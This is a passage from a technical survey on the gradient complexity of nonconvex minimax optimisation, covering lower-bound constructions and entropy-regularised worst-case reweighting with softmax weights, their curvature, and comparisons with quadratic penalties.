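| NC-C, game stationarity | mean-square smooth | ε^(−9/2) | ε⁻³ | 10⁶ to 10⁹ |

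In the example, strong concavity reduces the cost of reaching optimisation stationarity from 10⁶ to about 3 × 10⁴ exact gradients, and from 10¹² to 10⁹ stochastic gradients. The saving shrinks as κ grows. At κ = 1/ε², which is 10⁴ here, all three NC-SC bounds equal the NC-C bounds below them. This is why a penalty that shrinks with ε reproduces the NC-C exponents, as derived in a later section.

Two-timescale gradient descent ascent, the method from the last section, has much weaker guarantees. Lin and colleagues show that with exact gradients it needs at most on the order of κ²ε⁻² gradient evaluations in the NC-SC case and ε⁻⁶ in the NC-C case, or 10⁶ and 10¹² in the example. With stochastic gradients, the bounds are κ³ε⁻⁴ and ε⁻⁸.

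The faster exact-gradient methods add the envelope's term L‖z − x‖² to the objective and solve the resulting saddle-point problem with momentum, so the work on the opponent's side grows with √κ instead of κ. Until 2026, the bounds for the best of these methods on NC-C problems had extra logarithmic factors, because the methods solved each saddle-point problem to an accuracy that depended on ε. Pan and colleagues removed these factors by keeping the inner solver's state from one problem to the next, so each solve only has to cut the error by a fixed fraction. Zhang, Xu and So removed them without an inner loop by moving the centre x slightly after every step.

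### What was open before autumn 2026

Two 2021 papers, *Complexity Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Min-Max Optimization* (Li, Tian, Zhang and Jadbabaie) and *The Complexity of Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues), proved that NC-SC problems with exact gradients need at least √κ ε⁻² gradient evaluations. Algorithms known at the time already came within logarithmic factors of this bound.

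The stochastic case was less settled. The lower bound of Li, Tian and colleagues grew as κ^(1/3), while the best algorithm's guarantee grew as κ, a factor of 100 apart at κ = 1000. Under mean-square smoothness, there was no lower bound specific to NC-SC problems with a general stochastic objective.

For NC-C problems, even the power of ε was unknown. Minimisation is a special case of minimax in which the maximising variable has no effect, so its lower bounds of ε⁻² exact gradients and ε⁻⁴ stochastic gradients carry over. The best known algorithms needed ε⁻³ exact gradients (since 2019) or ε⁻⁶ stochastic gradients (since 2022). The lower bounds specific to NC-C problems covered only particular algorithms, such as gradient descent ascent and extragradient, so a better algorithm might have needed almost as few gradients as minimisation does.

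Six papers from September and October 2026 settled most of this question. Wu, Gu and Yang (*Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, 2026) proved the ε⁻³ and ε⁻⁶ bounds for optimisation stationarity. Both Pan et al. and Zhang, Xu and So proved the ε⁻³ bound and the ε^(−5/2) bound for game stationarity. Zhang, Wu and Yang proved the tight powers of κ for stochastic NC-SC problems, with key parts of the argument computer-checked in the proof language Lean. Zhou (*Tight Stochastic Condition-Number Dependence in Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, 2026) independently proved the linear dependence on κ. Song and Xu (*Lower Bounds for Stochastic First-Order Algorithms with Variance Reduction*, 2026) extended the ε⁻⁶ bound to algorithms that reuse samples.

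### What the lower bounds assume

Most of these results concern zero-respecting algorithms, which start with every coordinate at zero and change a coordinate only after some returned gradient had a nonzero entry there. Gradient descent ascent, extragradient and their usual momentum versions qualify. The two bounds by Pan and colleagues are stronger because they cover every deterministic algorithm that uses values and gradients of f, and they hold even if f is infinitely differentiable. Wu and colleagues leave the question open for arbitrary randomised algorithms on NC-C problems.

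The bounds also differ in their measure of success and in the range of ε they cover.

- **NC-SC, exact gradients.** The bound of Li, Tian and colleagues is of order √κ LΔ/ε² for zero-respecting algorithms, with ‖∇Φ(x)‖ ≤ ε as the target. Zhang, Xu and So prove the same order directly for optimisation and game stationarity.
- **NC-SC, stochastic gradients.** Zhang, Wu and Yang prove κLΔσ²/ε⁴ for κ ≥ 8 and ε² up to a constant times LΔ. Neither x nor y has any constraint, and the target can be a small gradient of Φ or of its Moreau envelope. Zhou's version needs κ ≥ 370 and σ ≥ ε, as well as a small ε. In return it matches the guarantee of an existing algorithm, SAPD+, under the same stationarity measure and the same measure of the initial gap.
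- **NC-SC, mean-square smooth oracle.** Zhang, Wu and Yang prove κ^(3/2)LΔσ/ε³ when σ/ε is at least √κ. They also require εσ to be at most a constant times LΔ√κ.
- **NC-C, optimisation stationarity.** Wu and colleagues prove L²DΔ/ε³ for exact gradients and L³D²Δσ²/ε⁶ for stochastic ones, when ε is at most a small constant times both √(LΔ) and LD. For exact gradients, Pan and colleagues cover every ε below √(8LΔ/3), beyond which the starting point is already stationary. Their bound is of order (LΔ/ε²)(1 + LD/ε), so it falls back to the baseline when LD is much smaller than ε.
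- **NC-C, game stationarity.** The exact-gradient bound is L^(3/2)D^(1/2)Δ/ε^(5/2), when ε is at most a small constant times both LD and Δ/D.

These lower bounds place no limit on the number of dimensions, and the hard functions used to prove them have more dimensions as ε gets smaller. Zhang, Wu and Yang list the low-dimensional case as open.

### The chain behind the lower bounds

The proofs build on a function whose coordinates an algorithm can discover only one at a time. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues introduced it for ordinary minimisation in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2020). It needs two ingredients. The switch ψ(t) is 0 up to t = 1/2 and then rises smoothly, passing through 1 at t = 1. The ramp φ(t) rises smoothly from 0 to about 4.1. The chain on T coordinates is

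H(u) = −φ(u₁) + Σ_{i=2..T} [ψ(−u_{i−1})φ(−u_i) − ψ(u_{i−1})φ(u_i)].

At u = 0 every switch is off, so only the gradient entry for u₁ is nonzero. Increasing u₁ lowers H. Once u₁ passes 1/2, its switch turns on and the entry for u₂ becomes nonzero, and the same happens for each later coordinate in turn. A zero-respecting algorithm therefore needs at least T gradients to move u_T away from zero.

Until then it cannot find a stationary point. If |u_T| is below 1, some i in the chain has |u_{i−1}| at least 1 and |u_i| below 1, counting the fixed first term as a coordinate u₀ = 1. At that i, the switch is at least 1 and the ramp's slope is greater than 1. The other terms act on u_i in the same direction, so they cannot cancel this slope, and the gradient of H has norm greater than 1.

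Rescaling turns this into a bound in ε. Let ℓ be the Lipschitz constant of ∇H, which doesn't depend on T, and let

F(x) = (Ls²/ℓ) H(x/s), with s = ℓε/L.

The gradient of F is L-Lipschitz, and its norm exceeds ε until the algorithm reaches the last coordinate. Since H(0) exceeds the minimum of H by at most 12T, the initial gap of F is at most 12Tℓε²/L. An initial gap of Δ therefore allows a chain of about LΔ/(12ℓε²) coordinates, which gives the ε⁻² baseline.

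An algorithm that isn't zero-respecting could progress faster by guessing, for example by moving all the coordinates at once. Pan and colleagues prevent this by adding extra dimensions and rotating the axes. A deterministic algorithm chooses each query from the earlier replies alone, so for any such algorithm they can choose the undiscovered directions to be orthogonal to all its queries so far.

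### How an opponent lengthens the chain

To make the problem harder than minimisation, the constructions place a path of dual coordinates, which belong to y, between consecutive links of the chain. In Wu and colleagues' version, each stage has two extra model coordinates a and b and a path y₁, …, y_N. Up to a constant multiple of L, the path contributes

−y₁²/(2N) − ½ Σ_{k<N} (y_k − y_{k+1})² + (a y₁ − ½ b y_N)/√N − (N−1)b²/(8N).

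Each coordinate of the path is coupled only to its neighbours. When a becomes nonzero, the next gradient has a nonzero entry for y₁, the one after that for y₂, and so on. The gradient for b is zero until y_N has moved, and moving b then exposes the next link of the main chain. Each stage therefore takes N + 3 evaluations instead of one.

The path's maximum over y is ½(a − b/2)² at any length, so the worst-case function Φ, the initial gap and the number of stages do not depend on the length. The length affects only how long the algorithm takes to find the slope of Φ.

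The length of the path also determines the condition number. Shifting all N coordinates by t moves the point a squared distance of Nt² but changes only the first quadratic term, by t²/(2N). The curvature in that direction is therefore 1/N², while the largest curvature is around 4, so κ is of order N². A problem with condition number κ allows paths of length of order √κ. With LΔ/ε² stages, this gives the NC-SC bound √κ LΔ/ε². Li, Tian and colleagues proved their bound with a path of this type.

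That bound grows without limit as μ goes to zero, yet ε⁻³ evaluations are enough for an NC-C problem. Wu and colleagues explain the apparent conflict by the size of the opponent's domain. The best reply puts each y_k near √N(a − b/2), so its distance from the origin is about N|a − b/2|. Since a and b are of order ε/L, the reply fits into a domain of diameter D only if N is at most of order LD/ε. Multiplying this limit on N by the number of stages gives L²DΔ/ε³. The example has 10⁴ stages with 100 dual coordinates each.

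So the hard NC-C function for accuracy ε is strongly concave, but with a κ of order 1/ε². The maximisation is over a ball with about 10⁶ dimensions, which is very different from choosing weights for a short list of losses. A later section discusses whether reweighting can be this hard.

### What noise adds

With stochastic gradients, the oracle can randomly hide the next coordinate. Suppose the true gradient entry that would reveal it is g. The oracle returns g/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. This estimate is unbiased and has variance g²(1 − p)/p, which stays within the allowed σ² if p is about g²/σ². The algorithm then needs about σ²/g² attempts on average to see the coordinate. In the plain chain, g is of order ε, so the lower bound increases from ε⁻² by a factor of σ²/ε², to σ²ε⁻⁴. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Carmon and colleagues, 2023) uses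 this argument.

An opponent makes the revealing entry fainter, so the algorithm has to wait longer. Zhang, Wu and Yang show this with what they call a quadratic lifting,

f(x,y) = αH(βy) − (ν/2)‖y − γx‖².

The chain H is now a function of the opponent's variable y, and the quadratic term keeps y close to γx. The constant ν is large enough that f is μ-strongly concave in y despite the curvature of αH(βy). Since α and β are chosen to make this curvature of order μ, ν is also of order μ. For f to be L-smooth, ν(1 + γ²) must be at most about L, so γ can be as large as order √κ.

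The opponent's best reply to x is close to γx, so Φ(x) is close to αH(βγx). If an algorithm finds a point x where ∇Φ is small, then ∇H is small at βγx, which takes no further queries to compute. A fast algorithm for the minimax problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for the chain. The quadratic term cannot help discover new coordinates, because its gradient in coordinate i is zero when x_i and y_i are both zero. New coordinates can be discovered only through αβ∇H(βy), the chain's part of the y-gradient.

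This part is much smaller than the gradient that the model has to reduce. By the chain rule,

∇Φ(x) = γ · αβ∇H(βy*(x)),

so when ∇Φ has size ε, the entries that reveal new coordinates have size of order ε/γ, or ε/√κ. The gate can then make the algorithm wait for κσ²/ε² attempts per coordinate instead of σ²/ε². In the example this is 10⁵ attempts for each of 10⁴ coordinates, or 10⁹ in all.

In this example, the curvature of Φ is of order L, although the general bound allows L(1 + κ). The extra factor of κ comes entirely from the small size of the opponent's gradient. Zhou's construction is different, with two dual variables for each link, but it also gives a signal of order ε/√κ. Both constructions leave the x-gradient exact and put all the noise into the y-gradient, which is usually the noisier one in reweighting too.

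For NC-C problems, Wu and colleagues put gates along the dual path. At the best reply, neighbouring path coordinates differ by b/(2√N), which makes the revealing entries of order ε/√N. Elsewhere the differences could be larger, and larger entries would make the gates open more often. They therefore replace the squares ½(y_k − y_{k+1})² with functions that are quadratic near zero and linear further out. The best reply lies in the quadratic part, so the maximum and Φ stay the same.

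The gate now imposes a wait of order Nσ²/ε² for each path coordinate. The total is

(LΔ/ε²) × N × (Nσ²/ε²), with N of order LD/ε,

which is L³D²Δσ²/ε⁶. In the example, 10⁴ stages with 100 coordinates each and 10⁶ attempts per coordinate make 10¹². The length of the path enters twice because a longer path has more coordinates to discover and each of them gives a fainter signal.

### Why variance reduction doesn't lower the NC-C rate

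A variance-reduction method keeps its old gradient estimate and adds the change in the gradient between the old point and the new one, measured on the same random sample. If the oracle is mean-square smooth and the two points are close, the noise in this change is small. In ordinary minimisation, this reduces the number of gradient evaluations from the order of ε⁻⁴ to the order of ε⁻³.

The gate described above breaks the smoothness condition because it hides the first coordinate that is still zero, so an arbitrarily small move of that coordinate changes which entry is hidden. Arjevani and colleagues use a gate that changes gradually instead, but the gradient estimate can then vary up to 1/√p times as fast as the true gradient. To stay within the limit L, the chain's curvature must be multiplied by √p, and a less curved chain with the same slopes has fewer coordinates for the same initial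 gap. The bound therefore grows by 1/√p instead of 1/p. Since √p is about ε/σ, the bound is of order ε⁻³.

Zhang, Wu and Yang's lower bounds with and without mean-square smoothness are both κLΔσ²/ε⁴ when σ/ε ≤ √κ. The chain in the quadratic lifting has curvature only of order μ, so it is much flatter than L allows. A gradual gate therefore fits without further flattening as long as 1/√p is at most of order κ, which is the same condition. When σ/ε is larger than √κ, mean-square smoothness lowers the bound to κ^(3/2)LΔσ/ε³. For σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is κ = 10⁴, and at κ = 10 variance reduction can reduce the number of gradient evaluations by a factor of about 30.

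The hard NC-C function has κ of order (LD/ε)², so √κ and σ/ε grow at the same rate as ε falls. This suggests that variance reduction can save at most a constant factor there, and Song and Xu prove that the ε⁻⁶ lower bound still holds. Their oracle is mean-square smooth, and in each round the algorithm may evaluate the same sample at any finite number of points, provided it chooses them all before seeing any replies. The lower bound counts rounds, so evaluating more points per round doesn't reduce it. *Single-Loop Stochastic Projected Damped Extragradient Methods for Nonconvex--(Strongly) Concave Minimax Optimization* gives a variance-reduced method and a simpler one without variance reduction, and both reach ε⁻⁶.

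### Game stationarity

With exact gradients, game stationarity needs ε^(−5/2) evaluations, or 10⁵ in the example. The opponent multiplies the baseline by √(LD/ε) instead of LD/ε. The lower bound needs a different hard function because the algorithm now returns y as well as x. A y that is far from the best reply can make the x-gradient small, so the proof has to rule out every y in the domain. Points on the boundary of Y are harder to rule out because the opponent's stationarity condition is looser there. Zhang, Xu and So add constraints under which a small residual forces y away from the spherical part of the boundary.

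Game stationarity takes fewer gradient evaluations to reach than optimisation stationarity, but using it to obtain optimisation stationarity takes more evaluations than finding optimisation stationarity directly. Converting from one to the other loses a square root, so optimisation stationarity at ε requires a game residual of order ε². Reaching that residual takes (ε²)^(−5/2) = ε⁻⁵ evaluations, compared with ε⁻³ for the direct approach.

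Nor is it always the cheaper target. Pan and colleagues give the cost of game stationarity for every ε as

√((1 + A)(1 + B)(1 + A + B)), with A = LΔ/ε² and B = LD/ε,

up to constants. If the starting x already minimises Φ, then Δ = 0 and optimisation stationarity costs nothing. Game stationarity still takes about LD/ε evaluations in the worst case, because the algorithm has to find a suitable y.

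With stochastic gradients, *Single-Loop Stochastic Projected Damped Extragradient Methods* proves an upper bound of ε⁻⁵, which variance reduction improves to ε^(−9/2), although it does not improve the known upper bound for optimisation stationarity. There appears to be no matching lower bound. None of the six papers from autumn 2026 has a lower bound for this case, so only the minimisation lower bounds of ε⁻⁴ and ε⁻³ carry over. The quadratic lifting doesn't give a stronger lower bound, at least with the parameters above. At x = 0 and y = 0 its x-gradient is zero and its y-gradient is of order ε/√κ, so for large κ the starting pair is already game-stationary.

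## What does an entropy term do to a maximum over the simplex?

Plain reweighting is NC-C, and a penalty on uneven weights makes it NC-SC. The usual choice is τ·KL(q‖uniform), built from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(q‖p) = Σ q_i log(q_i/p_i),

a measure of how far the weight vector q is from a reference vector p. When p is uniform, the divergence is Σ q_i log(n q_i). It is 0 for equal weights and reaches its maximum, log n, when one loss has all the weight. The temperature τ sets the price of unevenness and has the same units as a loss. The regularised worst case is

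Φ_τ(x) = max over q of Σ q_i ℓ_i(x) − τ·KL(q‖uniform).

### The best weights have a closed form

Let Z = Σ_j exp(ℓ_j/τ) and let p_i = exp(ℓ_i/τ)/Z. These are the softmax weights, which are positive and sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives ℓ_i = τ log p_i + τ log Z, and substituting this for ℓ_i turns the opponent's objective into

Σ q_i ℓ_i − τ·KL(q‖uniform) = τ log(Z/n) − τ·KL(q‖p).

Only the last term depends on q. Since log t ≤ t − 1, the divergence KL(q‖p) is at least Σ q_i − Σ p_i = 0, and it equals 0 only at q = p. The softmax weights are therefore the opponent's unique best reply, and the maximum is the log-sum-exp function

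Φ_τ(x) = τ log((1/n) Σ exp(ℓ_i(x)/τ)).

The identity also gives the exact cost of any other choice of weights, τ·KL(q‖p).

*On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (Gao and Pavel, 2017) derives the same weights from the first-order optimality conditions. The general result is the Gibbs variational principle, which *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues, 2026) states for any reference distribution, finite or infinite. With reference weights r_i in place of 1/n, the best weights are proportional to r_i exp(ℓ_i/τ). This is useful when groups differ in size, because if r_i is each group's share of the data, a large τ gives approximately the ordinary average over examples instead of an average over groups.

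With losses of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 and τ = 0.1, the exponentials are e¹⁰, e⁸ and e², or about 22,026, 2,981 and 7.4. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.880, 0.119 and 0.0003. The ratio of two weights is exp((ℓ_i − ℓ_j)/τ), which depends only on the difference between the losses, so a loss that is higher by 0.1 gets e times the weight. Subtracting the penalty of 0.073 from the weighted loss of 0.976 gives Φ_τ ≈ 0.903.

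The weights depend only on differences between losses, so a program can subtract the largest loss from all of them before exponentiating. Without this step, a loss of 1 at τ = 0.001 requires computing e¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too large for standard floating-point numbers.

### Two conventions and one common slip

Many papers add τ times the Shannon entropy H(q) = −Σ q_i log q_i instead of subtracting the KL penalty. Since KL(q‖uniform) = log n − H(q), this raises the objective by τ log n for every q. The best weights and the gradient in x stay the same, and the value becomes τ log Σ exp(ℓ_i/τ), which is 1.013 in the example. This value is above the largest loss by at most τ log n, as Gao and Pavel show, while Φ_τ is below it by at most the same amount. Two training runs that differ only in this convention make identical updates, but their loss curves are τ log n apart, so the gap changes if τ changes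 during the run.

By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of Φ_τ is Σ q_i ∇ℓ_i(x), where the q_i are the softmax weights. A program should therefore compute the weights, treat them as constants and differentiate the weighted loss. If automatic differentiation also goes through the weights, it adds (1/τ) times the covariance between the losses and their gradients, and the program minimises the weighted loss (0.976 in the example) instead of Φ_τ.

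### From the worst loss to the average loss

The temperature moves the objective between the two kinds of training with which this subject began. For the same three losses:

| τ | Weights | Φ_τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.989 |
| 0.1 | 0.880, 0.119, 0.0003 | 0.903 |
| 1 | 0.441, 0.361, 0.198 | 0.720 |
| 10 | 0.344, 0.338, 0.318 | 0.672 |

As τ goes to 0, Φ_τ rises to the largest loss. If k losses tie for the largest, the weight on each tends to 1/k. Without the penalty, any split of the weight among the tied losses is equally good for the opponent.

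As τ goes to infinity, the weights become equal and Φ_τ falls to the average, here 0.667. For large τ, expanding the exponential gives

Φ_τ ≈ average loss + (variance of the losses)/(2τ).

At τ = 10 the variance term is 0.0058, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between 0.672 and the average. So even when the entropy term keeps the weights close to uniform, the maximum includes a small penalty for uneven losses.

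Gao and Pavel also mention a probabilistic interpretation. If one adds independent Gumbel noise with scale τ to each loss and picks the largest total, loss i is picked with probability equal to its softmax weight. The regularised opponent's weights are therefore the average choice of an opponent who picks the largest noisy loss.

That is close to the practical reason for using softmax weights. Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization*, train one model across many devices and want it to work for the worst-off device. Their loss estimates are noisy, so the device that appears worst can change from round to round, which makes training oscillate. If noise reverses the order of two losses of 1.00 and 0.99, softmax weights at τ = 0.1 change only from 52.5:47.5 to 47.5:52.5.

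### Strong concavity in the 1-norm

The second derivative of the penalty with respect to q_i is τ/q_i. If the weights move in a direction h, the objective therefore curves downward by τ Σ h_i²/q_i. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this from below:

(Σ |h_i|)² = (Σ (|h_i|/√q_i)·√q_i)² ≤ (Σ h_i²/q_i)(Σ q_i) = Σ h_i²/q_i.

The curvature is thus at least τ‖h‖₁², where the 1-norm ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. This argument is a one-line hint in the slides of Nesterov (2012), in *Looking into the Black Box*. Beck and Teboulle (2003), in *Mirror descent and nonlinear projected subgradient methods for convex optimization*, give another elementary proof, which compares the slopes of the entropy at two weight vectors directly. Integrating the curvature twice along the line from p to q gives Pinsker's inequality,

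KL(q‖p) ≥ ½‖q − p‖₁²,

and hence strong concavity with parameter τ in the 1-norm.

The earlier definition of μ used the 2-norm. Any change h in the weights sums to zero, so ‖h‖₁² ≥ 2‖h‖₂², and strong concavity with parameter τ in the 1-norm gives μ = 2τ in the 2-norm. The 2-norm bound is much weaker than the 1-norm bound when many weights each change a little. Suppose n = 1000 and the opponent moves from uniform weights to equal weights on 500 of the losses. The KL penalty is τ log 2 ≈ 0.69τ. The 1-norm distance is 1, so Pinsker's inequality guarantees a penalty of at least 0.5τ. The squared 2-norm distance is 1/1000, so the 2-norm bound with μ = 2τ guarantees only 0.001τ.

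The 1-norm also gives a better bound on how fast the weights react to the model. Repeating the slope comparison from the strongly concave case in this norm gives

‖q(x) − q(x′)‖₁ ≤ (1/τ) max_i |ℓ_i(x) − ℓ_i(x′)| ≤ (G/τ)‖x − x′‖,

whatever the number of losses. In the 2-norm, Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the weights move at most 1/(2τ) times as far as the vector of losses does, and that no smaller constant works, although many papers use 1/τ. The same constant holds when one measures both changes in any other p-norm. It looks better than 1/τ, but n losses that each change by 0.01 make a vector that has moved 0.01√n in the 2-norm, so the resulting bound grows with n.

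The entropy's gradient is unbounded as a weight approaches zero, which is a drawback for methods that take gradient steps in q.

### The curvature of the regularised worst case

Differentiating the softmax weights gives ∇q_i = (q_i/τ)(∇ℓ_i − ḡ), where ḡ = Σ q_j ∇ℓ_j is the weighted average gradient. Differentiating ∇Φ_τ = Σ q_i ∇ℓ_i then gives

∇²Φ_τ = Σ q_i ∇²ℓ_i + (1/τ) Σ q_i (∇ℓ_i − ḡ)(∇ℓ_i − ḡ)ᵀ.

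The first term is the weighted average of the losses' own second derivatives, which are at most L in size. The sum in the second term is the covariance matrix of the loss gradients when one draws i with probability q_i. Along any direction, the gradients have components between −G and G, so their variance is at most G². The gradient of Φ_τ is therefore Lipschitz with constant

L + G²/τ.

The formula is C + BA⁻¹Bᵀ from the strongly concave case, applied to the simplex. As in that case, the added term adds only upward curvature, so Φ_τ stays L-weakly convex.

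For the losses x and −x, where L = 0 and G = 1, the regularised worst case is τ log cosh(x/τ). Its curvature at zero is 1/τ, so the bound is tight. Elsewhere the curvature can be much smaller, because the covariance is near zero where one loss has nearly all the weight or the gradients agree. If the three losses of the earlier example have slopes 1, −1 and 0, the variance under the weights 0.880, 0.119 and 0.0003 is 0.42, and the penalty contributes a curvature of 4.2, compared with a bound of 10.

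The general constant L(1 + κ) is far too pessimistic for reweighting. It bounds the added curvature by the squared norm of the matrix of mixed second derivatives, divided by μ. In reweighting, the columns of this matrix are the n loss gradients, and its norm can be as large as √n·G. With μ = 2τ, the bound can therefore reach nG²/(2τ), which for 1000 losses is 500 times the correct bound.

Smoothing a maximum by penalising its weights is a technique from convex optimisation. Nesterov (2005), in *Smooth minimization of non-smooth functions*, used it to reduce the number of iterations for a class of nonsmooth convex problems from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. An accelerated gradient method on a convex function with smoothness constant L takes a number of iterations proportional to √(L/ε). Smoothing to accuracy ε makes L of order 1/ε, so the number of iterations is of order 1/ε.

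Nesterov's method assumes that each loss is linear in x, apart from a shared smooth term. Beck and Teboulle (2012), in *Smoothing and First Order Methods*, extended it to any convex losses with Lipschitz gradients and proved the constant L + G²/τ. Their proof splits the change in ∇Φ_τ between x and x′ into two parts:

- With the weights fixed, the loss gradients change by at most L‖x − x′‖.
- With the loss gradients fixed, the weights change by at most (G/τ)‖x − x′‖ in the 1-norm, and each unit of change alters the average by at most G.

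Neither step relies on convexity of the losses, so the constant also holds for neural networks. The 1/ε rate that follows from the constant does require convexity. It is a guarantee about the global minimum, and nothing comparable holds for a nonconvex model.

### Entropy against a quadratic penalty

The penalty (μ/2)‖q − uniform‖² also makes the inner problem strongly concave, and it is simpler to analyse in the 2-norm. A fair comparison with the entropy term gives both the same worst-case value error δ, the largest amount by which the regularised value can fall below the largest loss.

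A corner of the simplex is at squared distance 1 − 1/n from the centre. The quadratic penalty therefore has δ = (μ/2)(1 − 1/n), so μ is about 2δ for large n. The entropy penalty has δ = τ log n, so τ = δ/log n.

Suppose that all n losses are equal at some x, and that half have gradient g and the other half −g, with ‖g‖ = G. Let the model move a small distance t along g.

- **Quadratic.** The best weights are 1/n + (ℓ_i − average)/μ while these are positive. Each weight changes by Gt/μ, and the n changes all push the weighted gradient the same way, so the gradient changes by nG²t/μ. The curvature is about nG²/(2δ).
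- **Entropy.** Each weight changes in proportion to its size, by Gt/(nτ). The n changes together alter the gradient by G²t/τ. The curvature is G² log n/δ, which is also the most that entropy can add for any gradients of size G.

For n = 1000, the factor in front of G²/δ is 500 with the quadratic penalty and 6.9 with entropy. With G = 1 and δ = 0.1, and ignoring the curvature of the losses themselves, a safe step for gradient descent on the regularised objective is about 0.0002 with the quadratic penalty and 0.014 with entropy. The quadratic penalty is large when a single weight is large, but small when many weights each change slightly. In this example, the 500 weights on the smaller losses fall from 0.001 to zero as soon as the two halves of the losses differ by 0.0004.

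This example is arguably unfair to the quadratic penalty. When the losses separate into two halves, the penalty's value error is only about 0.0001, far below the allowed 0.1, so a user who knew about the halves could choose a larger μ. Matching the curvature of entropy would require a μ of about 14.5, but then a single loss far above the other 999 would be underestimated by up to 7.2 instead of 0.1. In worst-case training the user rarely knows in advance which pattern will occur, so this advantage of entropy seems real.

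Nesterov's 2012 slides explain the comparison through the choice of norm. A penalty adds curvature ‖A‖²/(τσ), where A is the matrix of loss gradients and σ is the penalty's strong convexity. Both ‖A‖ and σ depend on the norm used for the weights. In the 1-norm, which suits entropy, ‖A‖ is the length of the longest loss gradient. In the 2-norm, ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A, which can be √n times larger.

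No smoothing can avoid the factor log n altogether. Samakhoana and Grimmer (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing*, study every convex function that approximates the maximum of n numbers and has a Lipschitz gradient in the sense used here, with the change in the losses measured by its largest entry and the change in the weights by the 1-norm. In the present terms, they prove that a smoothing with value error δ must have curvature of at least about 0.81·G² log n/δ in the worst case for large n. Another smoothing could therefore reduce entropy's curvature by at most about a fifth at the same error.

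### When the quadratic penalty is better

The table gives the largest curvature that each penalty adds, in units of G²/δ, for two arrangements of the gradients. In the first, the gradients are split between g and −g as evenly as n allows. In the second, they are at right angles to one another, as happens when no two tasks share parameters.

| n | Opposed: quadratic | Opposed: entropy | Right angles: quadratic | Right angles: entropy |
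|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 1000 | 500 | 6.9 | 0.50 | 3.5 |

With two or three losses, the quadratic penalty is better in both arrangements. Its values in the opposed case, 1/2 and 8/9, are the lower limits that Samakhoana and Grimmer prove for two and three losses, so no other smoothing can improve on them. With gradients at right angles, the quadratic penalty is better for every n, because the n changes in the weights affect n different directions and do not add up, which makes the 2-norm the right measure. A real model's loss gradients usually lie between these extremes, and one can estimate which penalty is better from the singular values of the gradient matrix.

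The quadratic penalty can also give a loss a weight of exactly zero. For the losses 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, with the same value error as entropy at τ = 0.1, the quadratic penalty has μ = 0.33 and the weights are 0.803, 0.197 and 0. The value happens to be 0.903 again. When a loss has zero weight, the model's update doesn't need its gradient, although the opponent still needs its value to compute the weight. Softmax weights are never zero, however far a loss lies below the others, and the tiny weights of thousands of easy examples can add up.

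Zero weights do not require the quadratic penalty, however. In *Optimal Approximation*, Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020) construct a piecewise-linear alternative to softmax that gives no weight to any option more than δ below the best. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 2 log n/δ when changes in the losses are measured in the ∞-norm and changes in the weights in the 1-norm. Softmax can keep the weighted loss within δ of the maximum with a constant of log n/δ, and no function can do so with a constant of smaller order. Epasto and colleagues also prove that no function with such a cut-off can have a finite Lipschitz constant if changes in the weights are measured by KL divergence, because the divergence is infinite when a weight rises from zero.

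Neither the KL nor the quadratic penalty stops the opponent from putting nearly all the weight on one loss, which is a risk if that loss comes from a mislabelled example. Gladin and colleagues modify the KL penalty so that no weight can exceed 1/(ρn), for a chosen ρ between 0 and 1. With n = 1000 and ρ = 0.01, no example can receive more than a tenth of the total weight.

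## How small must the entropy term be, and does the advantage survive?

The KL penalty makes the opponent's problem strongly concave, but training then minimises Φ_τ instead of the largest loss Φ. This is easier at a moderate temperature τ, because Φ_τ is smooth. To guarantee a nearly stationary point of Φ, however, τ has to shrink in proportion to ε², and Φ_τ then curves so sharply that minimising it takes as much computation as solving the original NC-C problem.

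### The error in value

KL(q‖uniform) lies between 0 and log n for every weight vector q. Subtracting the penalty therefore never raises the opponent's objective and lowers it by at most τ log n. The same is true of the maximum, so

0 ≤ Φ(x) − Φ_τ(x) ≤ τ log n.

The error depends on how many losses are close to the largest. If k losses tie for the largest and the rest are lower by many multiples of τ, the closed form for Φ_τ gives an error of about τ log(n/k). The error is zero when all the losses are equal and close to τ log n when one loss is far above the rest, which is the case worst-case training is meant to handle. For 100 losses and τ = 0.1, it can reach 0.46. The number of losses matters little, since keeping the same error with a million losses instead of 100 only requires dividing τ by three.

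Zhao (2020), in *A Primal Dual Smoothing Framework for Max-Structured Nonconvex Optimization*, proves this kind of bound for any penalty that is strongly convex in some norm, such as KL, which is strongly convex in the 1-norm. The error is at most the penalty's coefficient times the penalty's largest absolute value.

Φ_τ can be close to Φ in value while their gradients are far apart. For the losses x and −x, the slope of Φ_τ is tanh(x/τ), so at x = τ/10 it is about 0.1 for every τ > 0, while the slope of Φ is 1. Zhao's bound on the distance from ∇Φ_τ(x) to the nearest subgradient of Φ at the same x does not shrink with τ either; for weights on the simplex it is 2G. A useful comparison has to allow subgradients of Φ at points near x, as the Moreau envelope does.

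### From a stationary point of Φ_τ to one of Φ

Suppose ‖∇Φ_τ(x)‖ ≤ ε. As before, let x̂ be the minimiser of Φ(z) + L‖z − x‖² over z, and let x̂_τ be the minimiser of Φ_τ(z) + L‖z − x‖². Both Φ and Φ_τ are L-weakly convex, so both sums are L-strongly convex.

The quadratic term has zero gradient at z = x, so the gradient of the second sum there is ∇Φ_τ(x). Because the second sum has curvature at least L, its minimiser x̂_τ is within ε/L of x when this gradient has size ε.

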